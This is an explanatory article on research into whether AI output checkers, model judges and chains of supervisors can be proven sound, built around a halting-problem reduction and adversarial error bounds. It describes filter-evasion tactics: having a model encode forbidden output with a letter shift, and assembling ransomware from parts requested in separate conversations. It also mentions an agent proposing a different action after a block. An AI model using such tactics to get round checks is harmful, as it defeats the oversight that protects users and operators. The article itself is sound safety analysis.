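A language model that acts as a judge is also a program, so it can't be exact for an undecidable rule, however well its developers train it. A panel of judges has the same limit, because the judges and the code that counts their votes together form one program. Randomness doesn't remove the limit either, because a checker that makes random choices but always reaches a verdict is wrong at least half the time on at least one output.

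If a program could read any checker's code and certify whether it was sound, developers could use it to end the regress of checks on checks. Amer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this for every checker, even when the rule is as simple as a banned phrase. Their proof turns any program P into an odd but valid checker:

1. Count the characters in the output.
2. Run P for that many steps.
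3. Pass the output if P has finished by then, and block it otherwise.

If P never finishes, this checker blocks everything and is sound. If P finishes after, say, 5,000 steps, the checker passes every output of at least 5,000 characters, including those with the banned phrase, so it is unsound. Anyone who could always determine whether such a checker is sound could therefore solve the halting problem.

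People can still prove that a particular checker is sound, and LeanGuard does this for its decision procedure. This would be much harder for a model judge, because its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers and the rule it enforces often has no precise definition.

Other preprints reach similar conclusions about regress. According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), giving the job to a more capable supervisor reproduces the undecidability at every level. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues instead that an evaluator that can't tell certain cases apart can't confirm that its supervisor judges those cases correctly. Even if the chain of supervisors is finite, nobody has certified the one at the top.

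*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) presents a proof that adding layers of judges doesn't overcome the limits of the first judge if all of them work only from the same text. The proof doesn't cover a judge that examines the original document or a record of the search.

*Grading the Graders* (2026) suggests that a chain of judges can end at a program that answers a decidable question, at a definition, or at an agreed standard such as a unit of measurement. The date comparison is such a program, and the shop's 30-day limit is a definition. But a model still has to interpret a vaguely worded reply to decide whether it promises a refund.

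### Limited outputs and average errors

Real models stop at a length limit, so they have only finitely many possible outputs. A program with a complete list of the forbidden ones would be an exact checker. The list could be impossibly long, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 sequences of 100 tokens. Also, if the rule is undecidable, no algorithm can produce the right checker for every length limit. But the theorem doesn't rule out a short, practical checker for a particular system.

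Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study how much computation filters need. Amer and colleagues cite their result that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, there may be no efficient filter even where an exact one exists.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, so they give a second argument that also covers outputs of limited length. A user can ask the model to encode its answer, for example by shifting every letter three places in the alphabet, and then decode it herself. If the filter has no information about which codes she can reverse, any harmless-looking text could be an encoded forbidden one, so the filter has to block everything or nothing. The argument assumes that the model can carry out any encoding the user describes. It is consistent with the result of Amer and colleagues, whose rules are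 fixed sets of texts and don't depend on what a reader can decode.

Users can also combine harmless outputs into something harmful. In one of Glukhov and colleagues' examples, someone asks for the parts of a ransomware program in separate conversations and then puts them together. A checker that checks one output at a time could classify every part correctly and still not prevent the attack. The theorem by Amer and colleagues doesn't cover such attacks.

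A checker can be wrong about infinitely many texts and still rarely make a mistake in practice. Suppose the shop could collect the outputs that make up more than 99.9 percent of what its model produces and have each one judged correctly. A checker that passed only the permitted texts in this collection would be sound, and it would wrongly block less than 0.1 percent of outputs. In theory, such a checker exists for every rule and for any error rate above zero, however small. The theorem therefore sets no minimum average error rate, and developers still have to measure how well a checker works.

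A low average error rate may not hold against attackers, who look for the outputs that a checker gets wrong. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound for the resulting loss:

expected loss per use ≥ share of uses by attackers × their success rate × smallest loss from a success

If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs the shop at least $120, the expected loss is at least $12,000 per million conversations. A checker's error rates can also change once it is in use. Ray points out that recorded actions may not predict these rates, because an agent may propose a different action after a block.

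When a rule depends on the meaning or effect of an output, Amer and colleagues recommend stating how many errors are acceptable, in what kind of use and against which attackers. They add that blocking more isn't always safer, because a filter might withhold a warning or an unfamiliar method that someone needs to find a security flaw.

The preprint is a first version and doesn't seem to have attracted published criticism yet. It acknowledges that many of its results are close to earlier ones and is careful about what they imply. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, makes a broader claim, using a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that no set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, told the public that because of this result, some prompt can always get an AI system to break its rules. The theorems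 by Amer and colleagues don't support such a general claim. If every payment has to go through a correctly written program that rejects amounts above $200, no prompt can get a larger payment through, even if it completely fools the model.
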